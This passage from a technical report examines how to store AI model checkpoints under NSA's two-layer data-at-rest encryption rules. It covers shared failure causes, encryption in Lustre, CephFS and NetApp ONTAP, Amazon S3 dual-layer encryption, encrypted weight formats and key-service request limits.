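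The change makes sense because the manufacturer's name is only an indirect sign of independence. Two teams in one large company may share no code, and two companies may buy the same part from one supplier. Meijer and van Gastel found that the Crucial MX300 and SanDisk X600 use the same Marvell controller, despite their different brands and firmware. They copied the startup code from the Crucial drive and found a weakness in it that let them bypass the signature check on the SanDisk drive. Every drive with that controller had the same weakness.

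The two drives also had similar faults in code that their makers had written separately. On each drive, every valid password unlocked a single main key, and a copy of that key could be opened without a real password. Both companies had been trying to implement the same complicated standard. Separate development reduces the risk of a shared flaw, but people working from the same specification can still make the same mistake.

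A single disk-encryption layer may also have two makers. The Full Disk Encryption international Technical Community allows one vendor to supply the component that collects the credential and another to supply the encryption engine. A software company could therefore provide both the program that unlocks a self-encrypting drive and the software encryption on top of it. That company's code would handle the credentials for both layers, even though another company made the drive. An owner comparing layers should list the maker of each component.

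NSA is less strict about cryptographic libraries, the packages of ready-made code that carry out encryption and generate keys. Under requirement DAR-PS-5, using independently developed libraries in the two layers is only an objective. Two manufacturers may use the same open-source library. If its random number generator produced predictable keys, an attacker could guess the keys to both layers.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the use of separate cryptographic libraries optional. Few libraries have federal certification, so requiring a different one in each layer might rule out many otherwise good pairs. A widely used library also gets more scrutiny than one a company writes for itself. Still, NSA's *CSfC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists product diversity among the programme's typical safeguards, and a shared library reduces that diversity where a fault would do the most damage.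 An owner choosing between two similar pairs should prefer the one with separate libraries. HS and HF make this easier because a drive's controller usually runs its own cryptographic code.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose a drive leaves the building, and each of its layers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both have failed is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that defeats every layer at once, such as the theft of a file containing all the keys. The chance that the drive is readable becomes

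1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.000101,

or about 1 in 9,900.

| Number of layers | Chance of a readable drive with no shared cause | Chance with a shared cause of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 910 |
| Two | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The shared cause is ten times less likely than the failure of a single layer, yet it accounts for 99 percent of the remaining risk. The second layer therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about 11 instead of 1,000. Adding a third layer or making each product ten times more reliable would barely reduce the risk further. Halving the chance of the shared cause would nearly halve the total risk.

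These figures are invented, and the real ones could be much worse. If the outer layer were a drive like the MX100, a capable thief could reliably get through it, and the two layers together would protect the data about as well as the inner layer alone.

The example also treats each drive separately, although one failure can expose many drives at once. In the earlier example of a cluster with 10,000 drives, about 2,150 leave the building each year. With two independent layers, a thief would get one readable drive every 465 years on average, compared with one every four to five years with the shared cause. But if the shared cause is a leaked set of keys, there would be no readable drives for a long time, and then every drive covered by those keys would become readable together. That could give a thief enough drives to run the model, which scattered failures would almost never do.

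### Shared causes in a storage cluster

A cluster that satisfies DAR-PS-3 can still have several single points of failure that would defeat both layers. The most common is an administrator who configures both the drives and the software layer. That person can disable both by mistake, leave default passwords on both or sell the credentials for both. Large clusters make this worse because administrators run the same configuration script on thousands of servers.

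BitLocker's former default shows how easily a setting can remove a layer. When BitLocker detected a drive that offered its own encryption, it relied on that instead of encrypting in software. This left the owner with only the drive's layer, though he might have thought he had one from Microsoft and another from Samsung. Microsoft began changing this default after Meijer and van Gastel reported their findings. An owner can check for a missing layer by testing each one separately, for instance by unlocking the drive alone and confirming that its contents are still unreadable. Giving each layer to a different team also helps, provided that neither team has full control of the servers where both layers run.

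Restarting a server unattended can also expose both layers, because a program has to obtain and present the credential for each. If one startup program does both, anyone who can alter it can capture both credentials. If one security chip releases both secrets after a single check of the startup software, anyone who can get past that check can obtain both. In Lambertz's attack, the chip released the BitLocker key to an outdated but properly signed program. A second layer would have stopped him from reading the data only if its credential had come from somewhere else.

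A key service is a central server that stores keys or supplies them to other machines. If one service supplies both layers, an intruder needs to break into only one place, and a bad backup could destroy both sets of keys. NSA limits each management server to one layer for this reason, but two servers can still share a weakness. They may be virtual machines on one host, accept the same administrator's password, or send their backups to the same place. Any of these would bring back much of the risk that separating the servers was meant to remove.

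Firmware suppliers are harder for an owner to check, because a drive's label does not show who made the controller. The supplier matters most in the HH pairing, where two brands of equipment could contain the same controller. In HF and HS the inner layer is software, so a controller fault should open only the outer layer, though it would do so on every drive of that model. Each X600 drive, for example, contained the secret keys that SanDisk used to encrypt and sign firmware updates, so someone who extracted them from one drive could write firmware that all X600 drives would accept.

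If a checkpoint is split evenly between drives from two suppliers, a flaw in one supplier's drives would expose only half of it, which makes it harder for a thief to assemble a working model. But using two suppliers also makes it more likely that at least some of the drives have a flaw, and for classified information that matters more than limiting how much is exposed.

An intruder on a running server can also defeat both layers if the drive's firmware has a weakness. On the MX100, a maintenance command let host software change the controller's memory, and Meijer and van Gastel warned that malware could use the command to infect the drive's firmware. The same malware could copy the software layer's key from the server's memory. When the drive later failed and left the building, neither layer would protect its data, even though the layers came from different manufacturers and shared no code.

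## Disk and file encryption on a parallel file system

NSA builds its six pairings from disk encryption and file encryption, and it defines both with something like a personal computer in mind. A parallel file system can spread one file over hundreds of drives, so its owner has to work out what each term covers on that system before choosing a pairing.

### What the two definitions cover

The package takes its definition of full-disk encryption from NIST, which describes a product that encrypts everything on a computer's boot drive and requires the user to authenticate before the operating system starts. A storage server typically boots from one or two small drives and keeps its data on dozens of others, which it unlocks after the operating system is running. Read literally, NIST's definition covers the boot drives, which hold no weights, but not the drives that hold the checkpoints.

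Evaluators do not apply it that literally. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs Common Criteria evaluations in the United States, has issued a technical decision on testing network attached storage against the full-drive profiles. NetApp (2026) cites this decision in its volume encryption's security target, the document that sets out what a laboratory is to test. An owner can therefore be fairly confident that encrypted data drives count as full-disk encryption, even though the server unlocks them after it boots.

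Striping does not complicate disk encryption much, because an encrypting drive encrypts every sector it receives, whichever file the sector belongs to. In the 14 TB example, each accelerator saves a piece of about 850 MB. Suppose the file system cuts a piece into 1 MB strips and spreads them over 20 groups of ten drives, with a fifth of each group's space holding redundant data in case drives fail. Each of the 200 drives then holds a little over 5 MB of the piece and encrypts it independently, so the owner has to confirm that encryption is working on all of them.

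File encryption is harder to define on a parallel file system. Common Criteria defines it as encrypting individual files or sets of files, including volumes and containers, on an end user device, but a striped file is not on any single device. The program that encrypts it may run on a training server that stores nothing, with the encrypted strips held on storage servers that have no key.

Common Criteria could allow this arrangement. Encrypted files may stay on the local machine or go to other devices, and one of the three intended uses is encrypting a file to send it safely over an unprotected connection. A training server that encrypts its 850 MB piece and sends it to storage does much the same thing. NSA's own rules are more likely to prevent it, since the version 5.0 checklist limits a solution to a single end user device.

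The two categories also overlap, because a volume can fall under either. NetApp had its volume encryption evaluated as full-disk encryption. If another vendor had a similar product evaluated as file encryption, an owner could use it in different pairings from NetApp's. An owner should therefore go by the category in which NSA lists a product, not by its name or marketing.

Common Criteria leaves optional two file-encryption features that are more useful on a cluster than on a laptop. The first lets people with different passwords or smart cards open the same encrypted file, which is useful because several researchers may need one checkpoint. The second detects alterations to the encrypted data with an authenticated cipher, a keyed hash or a digital signature, and a product that has it must withhold any data that fails the check. For products without this second feature, Common Criteria assumes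 that nobody modifies the file in transit. On a parallel file system, every save and load crosses a network, so the owner would be relying heavily on that assumption.

Common Criteria accepts products that derive a file's encryption key directly from a password, but changing the password then requires re-encrypting the file. It also accepts designs in which a key encryption key protects a randomly generated file key. With these designs, the owner of a 14 TB checkpoint can change the password by rewriting a few bytes per file.

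### Where encryption can sit along the write path

A piece of a checkpoint passes through five places where software or hardware could encrypt it. Once the piece is in host memory, the training program asks the operating system to save it. The file-system client, the part of the parallel file system that runs on the training server, usually caches the data in memory, then divides it into strips and sends them over the network. Each storage server writes the strips it receives to a volume, a logical disk that may combine many physical drives. The drives then write the data to flash or magnetic platters.

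| Where encryption happens | Example | Who can still read the plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | Software that encrypts each piece before saving it | Anyone who controls the training server |
| File-system client | Lustre client encryption | Anyone who controls the training server, and its other users if file permissions allow |
| Storage server | Dm-crypt on the server's disks | Anyone who controls a training server or storage server, or who taps an unencrypted link between them |
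| Volume in a storage array | NetApp Volume Encryption | Anyone who controls a training server or the array's controllers, or who taps an unencrypted link between them |
| Drive | Self-encrypting drive | Anyone who controls any machine on the path, or who taps the cable to the drive |

An owner can combine these places in two main ways. One is to put both layers at the storage end, for instance dm-crypt on top of self-encrypting drives, which follows the HS pairing. This design protects drives that leave the building, but anyone who takes over a storage server can read red data.

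If the file-system client provides the inner layer and self-encrypting drives provide the outer one, the design resembles HF. Someone who takes over a storage server or taps the network then gets only gray data, but the inner key has to be on the training servers. The 16,384 GPUs in Meta's largest Llama 3 run would fill 2,048 servers at eight GPUs each, and every server that saves or loads a piece of the checkpoint needs a key that decrypts it. If the run uses a single master key, an intruder on any one of those servers could probably decrypt the whole checkpoint.

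The HF design protects better against a dishonest storage administrator, while the HS design keeps both sets of keys off the training servers. Neither design stops an intruder who has taken over the training job. For most owners, the choice will also depend on which products have passed an evaluation, and that favours HS.

### Encryption in Lustre

Lustre clients can encrypt data as they write it and decrypt it as they read it. Whamcloud, the company that leads Lustre's development, states in its presentation *Lustre Client Encryption* (2024) that the goal is to protect data at rest and in transit between clients and servers. The client uses fscrypt, the Linux kernel's file encryption code, which several local file systems also use. Lustre 2.14 introduced encryption of file contents, and version 2.15 added encryption of filenames, the latter according to Buisson's *Lustre Client Encryption*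 (2022).

A user turns on encryption for a directory and supplies the key that protects it. The client holds a master key for the directory in memory and derives a separate key for each file. *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2024) lists the requirements for this design. For example, users must be able to change their own key without re-encrypting files, and nobody should be able to read the files once the master key has left memory. Encryption also has to work under a batch scheduler, which starts jobs when machines become free, often with no user present.

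The storage servers only store and return ciphertext, so they do not need the master key. The cache on the training server always holds plaintext, because programs read and change the data there. Once someone has unlocked a directory, fscrypt relies on ordinary file permissions to keep out other users of the same server.

Documentation that Simmons, a Lustre developer, submitted for the Linux kernel confirms that fscrypt's access rules apply to Lustre, so fscrypt's limits are relevant too. According to the kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, fscrypt keeps files confidential if an attacker obtains the storage offline at a single point in time. That covers a stolen drive but not a dishonest storage administrator, who can copy the encrypted strips after every save and compare the copies.

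Fscrypt normally encrypts file contents with XTS, so an unchanged 16-byte block in the same place in the same file produces the same ciphertext. If a team fine-tunes a model while keeping half of its layers fixed, and overwrites one checkpoint file at every save, an administrator who compares the ciphertext from two saves could see which half of the file had changed, though he could not read any weights. Saving each checkpoint as a new file avoids this, because each file has its own key.

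Encryption is also much easier to set up before training begins, because fscrypt can't encrypt existing files in place and requires an empty directory at the start. The University of Tübingen, which offers encrypted folders on its Lustre system, tells users to copy existing data into a new encrypted directory. The original files stay unencrypted until users delete them, and even then traces may remain on the drives.

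### Encryption in Storage Scale and CephFS

IBM Storage Scale also encrypts on the machine that writes the file. Each file has its own key, which is protected by a master key stored on a separate key server. Administrators write rules that determine which files to encrypt and which master key to use, so each model can have its own master key. Storage Scale encrypts file contents but not metadata, the information that a file system keeps about each file, so filenames remain readable.

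CephFS, the file system of the open-source storage platform Ceph, uses fscrypt on the client, as Lustre does. According to Ceph, a client with the master key works normally, while one without it sees scrambled filenames and gets an error if it tries to open a file. An older client without fscrypt support sees the same scrambled names but can still carry out some operations on the encrypted data, an arrangement Ceph discourages. A program on such a client could presumably damage a checkpoint it cannot read, so every machine that mounts the file system should run a client that supports fscrypt.

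All three systems encrypt at the client, which may be a gateway rather than the training server. A gateway is a server that mounts the parallel file system and shares it with researchers over a more common protocol such as NFS. It has the key and decrypts the data, which may then travel to the researcher's computer unencrypted. An owner who relies on client encryption to protect data on the network has to check these connections as well.

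None of these features counts as a layer under the package unless the specific product and version are on NSA's Components List. It is not obvious who would submit fscrypt for evaluation. Under Common Criteria, the kernel that comes with an operating system is part of the platform and outside the product under test, but file encryption bundled with a platform should still meet the same requirements. A Linux distributor or storage vendor could therefore seek an evaluation. It would have to show that data stay inaccessible to anyone without the right credential, which could be difficult because fscrypt relies on file permissions after unlocking.

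An owner designing a new cluster should assume that a parallel file system's own encryption doesn't qualify until they find it on the CSfC Components List. It can still be worth using on top of two approved layers. The approved layers would be used to meet the package's requirements, and the file system's client-side encryption would make it harder for an intruder on a storage server to read the weights.

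### NetApp ONTAP as an evaluated pair

NetApp is the clearest example of a large storage vendor that has had two layers of encryption evaluated. Its operating system, ONTAP, runs on storage arrays that serve files and block storage (raw disk space that another machine can format). NetApp (2021) claimed that ONTAP was the first enterprise storage platform validated for the Data-at-Rest package, and its two encryption products do fit the HS pairing.

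The hardware layer is NetApp Storage Encryption, which uses self-encrypting drives from other manufacturers. ONTAP gives each drive a 32-byte authentication key, which the drive uses to protect its data encryption key. According to the product's security target (NetApp, 2026), all controllers in a cluster share one key encryption key, and an administrator's passphrase of 64 to 256 characters serves as a credential.

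The software layer is NetApp Volume Encryption. ONTAP encrypts each volume with a separate key before the data reaches the drives, which encrypt it again. Checkpoints of different models can therefore have different keys if they are stored on different volumes, whereas ordinary disk encryption typically uses one key for everything on a drive. But ONTAP has access to all the volume keys while running, so using separate keys doesn't protect the data from someone who controls the array.

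In its evaluations, NetApp claims both full-drive profiles for volume encryption, one covering credentials and the other the encryption engine. For storage encryption it claims only the credential profile, because the drive does the encrypting. A laboratory that tested the NetApp product would therefore not have tested how a particular drive handles its keys, which is where Meijer and van Gastel found the worst faults. NetApp requires drives that have passed a separate federal certification, and an owner should get the certificate for the exact drive model and firmware in the array.

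Both layers carry NetApp's name, so under DAR-PS-3 they are acceptable only if NSA has judged them independent. The drives' own encryption comes from other companies, which supports that judgement, although ONTAP manages the credentials for both layers.

The approval covers only particular versions. NetApp's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Program* (December 2025) says that ONTAP 9.14.1 is the version on the Components List for both layers and that several earlier versions are archived. According to sec-certs, a website that collects records of security certificates, the certificate for volume encryption on 9.14.1 runs from 18 November 2024 to 18 November 2026, which leaves about six weeks as of early October 2026. NetApp's security targets for version 9.16.1 are dated 25 February 2026, which suggests that a replacement is well advanced or complete. A security target is not a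 certificate, so an owner should confirm that NSA lists 9.16.1 before relying on it.

The certificate lasts two years, so the owner of an array that stays in service for five years should expect to move to newer evaluated versions of ONTAP several times. Each upgrade affects a system that a training run may need at any hour.

Owners also need to check that the evaluation covers their hardware. The security target for volume encryption on 9.16.1 lists nearly 50 controller models, from small units with a dozen internal drives to large all-flash systems. It does not include AFX, the storage line that NetApp introduced in October 2025 for AI work.

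ONTAP can work with Lustre, although this does not make Lustre an approved product. An ONTAP array can provide block storage to Lustre's servers, which format it and spread checkpoint files across several arrays. Both approved layers then sit below Lustre, within the same array, which fits the single-device limit better than splitting them between machines. Alternatively, the training servers can read and write files on ONTAP directly. This removes a layer of software, but the owner would need to test whether ONTAP can handle thousands of simultaneous writes.

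NetApp says the validated product can host secret and top secret data, but the owner of a classified system still has to register the complete solution with NSA.

### Plaintext outside the encrypted files

The package warns that swap space, crash dumps, temporary files and snapshots can hold classified data outside the area an encryption product protects. The warning matters most with file encryption, which covers only the files or directories someone has selected. In an HF design, a copy outside that selection has one layer of encryption instead of two if it is on a self-encrypting drive, and may have none if it is on a training server's ordinary local drive.

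Common Criteria evaluations of file-encryption products count leftover plaintext as a threat, since an attacker could find it with forensic tools. But they also assume that users won't leave a machine with sensitive information still on its drives. An approved product may clean up its own temporary data but have no control over what the training software or operating system writes elsewhere.

Swap is drive space that an operating system uses when memory runs short. In the 14 TB example, a server with eight GPUs holds about 6.8 GB of the checkpoint in host memory at each save, in eight pieces. If memory is tight, the operating system may move some of this data to the local drive. The simplest remedy is to turn swap off, which many clusters already do because swapping slows their jobs. A server that needs swap can encrypt it with a random key that it discards at each restart, but under the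 package the drive would still need two approved layers of encryption.

A crash dump is a copy of memory that the system saves after a failure so that engineers can find the cause. If the training program crashes, its dump can include whole pieces of the checkpoint. A Linux kernel dump is usually smaller because administrators often filter out the memory that belongs to programs. However, the filter retains the kernel's own memory, where fscrypt and dm-crypt keep their keys, so a small dump with no weights in it could still contain the keys needed to decrypt all of them. Many clusters send dumps to a central server, which then needs the same protection as the checkpoint storage.

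Failures are frequent enough to make this a routine problem. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a run would produce about eight dumps a day if every interruption left one. An owner can disable dumps during classified runs, but then engineers lose some of the evidence they need to keep the cluster working. A reasonable compromise is to write dumps only to storage with both layers of encryption and delete them after a few days.

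Temporary copies of a checkpoint are often deliberate. Some clusters keep copies on local flash for quick restarts. Researchers also make copies when they convert a checkpoint to another format or merge its thousands of pieces into a few large files. These copies contain complete, usable weights, and a conversion program may put them in a default temporary folder that nobody thought to encrypt.

One solution is to give training servers no permanent storage, so that they have no local drive to protect. They can start from an image on the network and keep temporary files in memory. Every checkpoint then has to go to shared storage, which is slower than saving to a local drive. If that slows training too much, the servers can save checkpoints locally, but they then hold classified data at rest and need their own two layers of encryption, such as self-encrypting drives with approved disk-encryption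 software.

A snapshot preserves the state of a file system or virtual machine at a particular moment. A snapshot of encrypted files contains the same ciphertext as the originals, so it does not expose them. Snapshots also keep old data available, so a checkpoint deleted on Monday may still be in Sunday's snapshot. A snapshot taken before encryption was turned on may contain the weights in plaintext.

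Virtual machine snapshots are more dangerous because they can include memory. A snapshot of a running training server could contain both the weights and the keys in use. Anyone who obtains the file can search it at leisure, without physical access to the server. Administrators should exclude memory from snapshots of any machine that handles checkpoints, or encrypt the snapshots with the same two layers as the checkpoints.

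### Filenames and other metadata

Requirement DAR-GD-16 prohibits sensitive information in filenames. Researchers tend to give checkpoints descriptive names because they need to tell hundreds of them apart. A directory called "intercept-translation-1T-step-48000" would reveal the model's purpose, size and training progress. An owner can use neutral names such as "run-0417/0048" and keep an encrypted file that lists what each name refers to.

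This rule still applies when filenames are encrypted. The Lustre client encrypts names before sending them to the server, but the same names often appear in job scripts, scheduler records, error messages and monitoring systems. Those records may be on machines with no approved encryption. Training software usually builds directory names from the run's settings, so the owner should change the naming pattern there and not rely on each researcher to remember the rule.

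Neutral names do not hide other metadata, which can reveal even more. According to its user guide, fscrypt does not encrypt timestamps, file sizes, the number of files or extended attributes (extra labels that programs can attach to a file). Someone who sees this information for a training run can learn a good deal about the model without reading any weights.

| Readable metadata | What an observer could infer in the 14 TB example |
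|---|---|
| Total size of a checkpoint | About 1 trillion parameters, at 14 bytes each |
| Number of files | 16,384 accelerators, if each saves one file |
| Time between checkpoints | How often the operators save, and when the run stopped or restarted |
| First and last timestamps | How long the training run lasted |

The estimates depend on knowing the checkpoint's format. If smaller optimizer data reduced the checkpoint to 10 bytes per parameter, 14 TB would hold a model with 1.4 trillion parameters. An observer could determine the parameter count from the size of a separate copy of the working weights, and could also estimate how much computing power was used to train the model from the number of accelerators and the length of the run.

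For some classified programmes, these facts may themselves be sensitive. The choice of pairing then matters, because a file system keeps sizes and timestamps on its own metadata drives. In an HS design, both layers encrypt everything on those drives, so a thief who steals one learns nothing from it. In an HF design with fscrypt as the inner layer, only the drive's encryption protects sizes and timestamps. An owner who needs two layers for them should put two disk-encryption layers on the metadata servers, even if the rest of the cluster uses file encryption. An administrator who can list the directory on the running system could still see the metadata. Padding the files to a standard size or combining them into fewer, larger ones would obscure some of it, but would take more storage or add work at each save.

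## Two layers of encryption in an object store

When an organisation keeps checkpoints in a commercial cloud's object store, the provider chooses which drives hold each piece, how many copies to keep and when to scrap the hardware. The customer can't test whether a particular drive encrypts its data or track a failed drive after it leaves the building. Many of the package's rules therefore cover things a cloud customer can neither do nor check.

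An organisation that deletes a checkpoint from its own cluster can work out which drives held the files and destroy them if necessary. In the cloud, a delete request makes the objects unavailable to the customer, but the provider decides when to overwrite the underlying copies. The customer's main control is the encryption key, because leftover copies are useless to anyone who cannot obtain it. The provider also has to read each object's name to find it, so the package's rule against sensitive filenames is also relevant to object names.

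### How Amazon S3 applies two layers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed one S3 feature, dual-layer server-side encryption (DSSE-KMS), with the package in mind and introduced it in June 2023. "Server-side" means S3 encrypts each object after receiving it. KMS is AWS's Key Management Service, which holds master keys and uses them to protect the keys that encrypt data.

When a program uploads an object, KMS generates a data key for it and S3 encrypts the object with that key. S3 then encrypts the result with a second key, which AWS's user guide describes as managed by S3. Both layers use AES with 256-bit keys in Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which produces a short tag alongside the encrypted data. If someone alters the data, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails, a check that most disk encryption lacks. Each layer also uses its own cryptographic library, according to AWS's launch post,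 *Amazon S3 Dual-Layer Server-Side Encryption*.

AWS numbers the layers in the order S3 applies them, while NSA names them in the order someone opens them. AWS's first layer, which uses the KMS key, corresponds to the package's inner layer.

In its launch post, AWS told customers that they control the data keys for both layers, but according to its current user guide, S3 manages the second key. Customers can set permissions on their KMS master key and schedule its rotation. AWS documents no equivalent controls for the second layer, so an owner should plan on controlling only the inner layer.

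### What a caller has to present

A program requests two layers of encryption by adding the header `x-amz-server-side-encryption`, with the value `aws:kms:dsse`, to its upload request. A header is a labelled line of text, and another one can name the KMS key to use. AWS's *Specifying dual-layer server-side encryption with Amazon KMS keys (DSSE-KMS)* explains that S3 returns the first header in its reply to confirm that it stored the object this way. The owner of a bucket, a named container for objects, can also make DSSE-KMS the bucket's default so that programs can leave the header out.

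A bucket owner can also attach a policy that rejects uploads without two layers of encryption. The example policy in the AWS user guide rejects any upload request that lacks the header, which would include requests from a program that relies on the bucket's default encryption. Under this policy, training software needs to send the header explicitly, or its saves will fail.

Downloads need no special header. The caller signs the request with the credentials of an AWS account, and if that account is allowed to read the object and use the KMS key, S3 removes both layers and returns the plaintext over an encrypted connection. AWS promotes this as a convenience, since existing programs work without changes and other AWS services can analyse the data. An intruder who has stolen the training job's credentials can get the plaintext in the same way.

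The KMS key must be in the same region (AWS's term for a group of nearby data centres) as the bucket, so a checkpoint backed up to another region needs a key there as well. S3 also encrypts the checksum it keeps for each object. If the checksum were readable, someone with a copy of a public model could compare checksums and learn whether an agency was storing the same file.

### Does DSSE-KMS satisfy the package?

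*Amazon S3 announces dual-layer server-side encryption for compliance workloads* (AWS, 2023) describes DSSE-KMS as "designed to meet" version 5.0's guidance on two layers and CNSSP 15, the policy on which public algorithms national security systems may use. This is a vendor's description of its own design. In its launch post and user guide, AWS does not claim a place on the Components List or a registration with NSA.

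A cloud service would also be awkward to list. A NetApp customer can stay on an approved version of ONTAP until NSA approves another, but AWS updates S3 on its own schedule and doesn't let customers stay on an older version.

AWS also describes features such as DSSE-KMS as "vetted and accepted for use on top-secret workloads", but does not say who vetted them or how. An agency may be able to approve a cloud service through its own accreditation process without using CSfC, so the statement could be true even if NSA has never considered DSSE-KMS as a CSfC solution.

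The claim also predates the approval of version 5.1.0 by NSA.

| Requirement | Result for DSSE-KMS | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strong approved algorithm in both layers | Met | AWS uses AES-256 in each |
| One of the six accepted pairings | Not met | Both layers encrypt objects, and neither encrypts a disk |
| Products from different makers, or judged independent by NSA | Not publicly known | AWS supplies both layers and cites no judgement by NSA |
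| Separate cryptographic libraries (an objective only) | Met | AWS states that each layer has its own |
| A unique credential for each layer | Not met | One signed request opens both |
| Evaluated products from the Components List | Not publicly known | AWS claims no listing for either layer |
| Physical control by the data's owner | Not met | The customer has no access to the drives |
| Adequate physical control by the provider | Not publicly known | Customers cannot follow individual drives |

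In every pairing that NSA accepts, the outer layer is disk or platform encryption, whereas DSSE-KMS is closer to file encryption applied twice. AWS may also encrypt the drives beneath S3. If so, an evaluated disk layer could in principle pair with one of the object layers, but AWS would have to provide the evidence.

An owner can grant permission to read an object separately from permission to use its KMS key, so a storage administrator who has only the first cannot read the weights. This separation is useful, but the training job's account needs both permissions, and anyone who steals its credentials gets both. The S3-managed key has no credential that the customer can set or withhold.

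DSSE-KMS is therefore a reasonable extra precaution for a private company that already keeps checkpoints in S3 and worries about flaws in encryption software, but AWS hasn't published enough evidence for an agency to treat it as a CSfC solution.

### A store that the owner runs

An organisation can run a similar interface on its own hardware. Ceph, for instance, has an object gateway that accepts S3-style requests and passes the data to storage servers. Those servers can encrypt their drives with dm-crypt, or the owner can install self-encrypting drives. The gateway can also encrypt each object before sending it to the storage servers. This puts an object layer on top of a disk layer, which resembles the SF and HF pairings much more closely than DSSE-KMS does.

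The owner also regains control of the drives, so staff can remove one, check that it is unreadable without its key, and track it until they destroy it. They can test the object layer separately by reading an object's data from a storage server without going through the gateway.

NSA would still have to list both products and agree that encrypting objects is a form of file encryption. The gateway and the drives are usually in different machines, which raises the same question about the single-device limit as client-side encryption in a parallel file system.

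Separating the keys is easier. Ceph normally keeps the keys for dm-crypt drives on its monitors, the servers that track the state of the cluster. If the gateway gets its object keys from a separate key server run by another team, someone who steals a copy of the monitors' data can decrypt only the outer layer.

### Encrypting before upload

The training servers can also encrypt each piece themselves and upload only ciphertext. If the store then adds its own encryption, the data has two layers with separately held keys. Someone who steals the storage account's credentials gets only gray data, and the client's key alone gives no access to the stored data. This serves the purpose of separate credentials much better than DSSE-KMS does, although an owner would still need to use listed products and get NSA's agreement to put the layers on different machines.

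This approach requires the owner to deliver keys to every server that saves or loads a checkpoint and to back up those keys for as long as the weights matter. It also prevents AWS's analysis services from reading the data, and it does not stop an intruder who controls the training job from reading the weights. AWS advertises DSSE-KMS as a way to avoid the infrastructure that this approach requires.

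The main benefit is that the store's operator sees much less.

| Arrangement | What the operator of the running store could read |
|---|---|
| DSSE-KMS | Potentially everything, because S3 handles the plaintext during each upload and download |
| Ceph with drive and gateway encryption | Plaintext on the gateway, but only ciphertext on the storage servers |
| Client-side encryption before upload | Object names, sizes and the times of requests |

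An owner who encrypts on the client can hide the names by using random ones. Sizes and times are harder to disguise, and they reveal as much about a model in an object store as in a file system.

### Encrypted formats for weight files

Encrypting a whole AI model file is inconvenient because programs often need only part of it. Many developers publish weights in Safetensors, a format from the AI company Hugging Face. A Safetensors file stores weights as tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as matrices, and begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position. A program reads the header and then fetches the tensors it needs. If the header is encrypted along with everything else, the program has to decrypt the whole file first.

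*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an encrypted version of Safetensors that avoids this. The software encrypts each tensor with its own random data key and leaves the header readable. It then encrypts the data keys with a master key and stores them in the header with each tensor's GCM tag. The person saving the model signs the header, so a program can detect a changed header from the signature and a changed or substituted tensor from the signed tags.

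The header can also contain rules about who may load the model and on what kind of machine. The loading program sends the header and measurements of its machine to a key broker, a server that releases the master key only if the rules are satisfied. The researchers assume this broker is trustworthy and leave its protection out of their design. Otherwise, they consider nearly the same adversary as NSA does, someone who has the complete file but no keys.

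They tested the format on six of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using a server with 512 GB of memory and a hard drive. They repeated each measurement 20 times. The results for the largest model were as follows.

| Operation | Safetensors | Fully encrypted CryptoTensors |
|---|---|---|
| Save from PyTorch | 76.9 s | 150.4 s |
| Save from NumPy | 76.0 s | 139.1 s |
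| Load into PyTorch | 1.6 s | 95.3 s |
| Load into NumPy | 41.4 s | 95.0 s |

Encryption made saving about 62 percent slower on average across the six models. It added only about 0.25 KB per tensor to the files, or 178 KB for the largest model.

AES caused only a small part of the delay. Encrypting one tensor of about 300 MiB added 0.21 seconds to the save. Copying the data in memory took 78 percent of that time, and the encryption itself took 22 percent. On loading, decryption took about 14 percent of the total, and copying the data and passing it to Python took most of the rest. A better implementation could probably remove much of this overhead without changing the format.

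The loading figures also overstate the slowdown an owner would see. The largest model has about 65 GB of weights, which a hard drive would take several minutes to read. PyTorch could load it in 1.6 seconds only if the file was already in memory. A program that fetches a checkpoint from distant storage will spend longer waiting for the data, so decryption will account for a smaller share of the total loading time.

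Memory use may matter more. Saving directly to a file raised peak memory by about half, and loading into PyTorch roughly tripled it. In the 14 TB example, each training server saves only about 6.8 GB, so an extra copy during a save would be manageable, but a machine that loads a whole model has less memory to spare.

The format's readable header contains tensor names and shapes, which describe the model's architecture, so if the weights are classified, another layer has to protect the header. Zhu and colleagues also let users encrypt only some of the tensors, and found that encrypting 10 percent of them in an 8-billion-parameter model added about 5 percent to the saving time. Partial encryption might be enough for a company if a thief couldn't use the model without the encrypted tensors, but under the package it would leave most of the classified data without a required layer. The software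 is also a proof of concept, so it can't count as one of the two required layers.

*LoREnc* (2026) describes a different way to protect stored weights. The store holds altered weights, and an authorised user combines them with a correction kept in a secure environment. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it takes much less space than the weights. The user's machine applies it during each calculation and never holds the original base model. The researchers tested the method mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, and measured how well it resisted attempts to recover the weights. A thief still gets a readable file of altered numbers, and the protection depends on the thief being unable to repair them. NSA requires AES encryption of all the data, so a method like this could only supplement the two layers.

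### Counting the key requests

Every encrypted object needs a key, so a large cluster can generate many key requests at once. Suppose the 14 TB checkpoint is stored as 14,000 objects of 1 GB. With S3's ordinary single-layer KMS encryption, S3 sends KMS one request for a new data key per upload and one decryption request per download. One save therefore takes 14,000 requests. If 1,000 hosts each read every object, they generate 14 million requests.

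DSSE-KMS needs more requests than this, but AWS does not publish how many. If each object took two requests, the totals would be 28,000 and 28 million.

AWS's *Request quotas* lists a default limit of 10,000 requests per second in most regions, 20,000 in six others and 100,000 in three of the largest. All activity in a customer's account in a given region counts towards that region's limit. AWS doubled its defaults in July 2024, including in the GovCloud regions it runs for government customers (AWS, 2024). Customers can ask for a higher limit, except when they keep master keys in their own dedicated hardware, which AWS calls a custom key store. The limit there is fixed at 1,800 requests per second.

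At 10,000 requests per second, KMS could handle one save in 1.4 seconds and the 14 million reads in about 23 minutes. With a custom key store, the reads would take about two hours and ten minutes.

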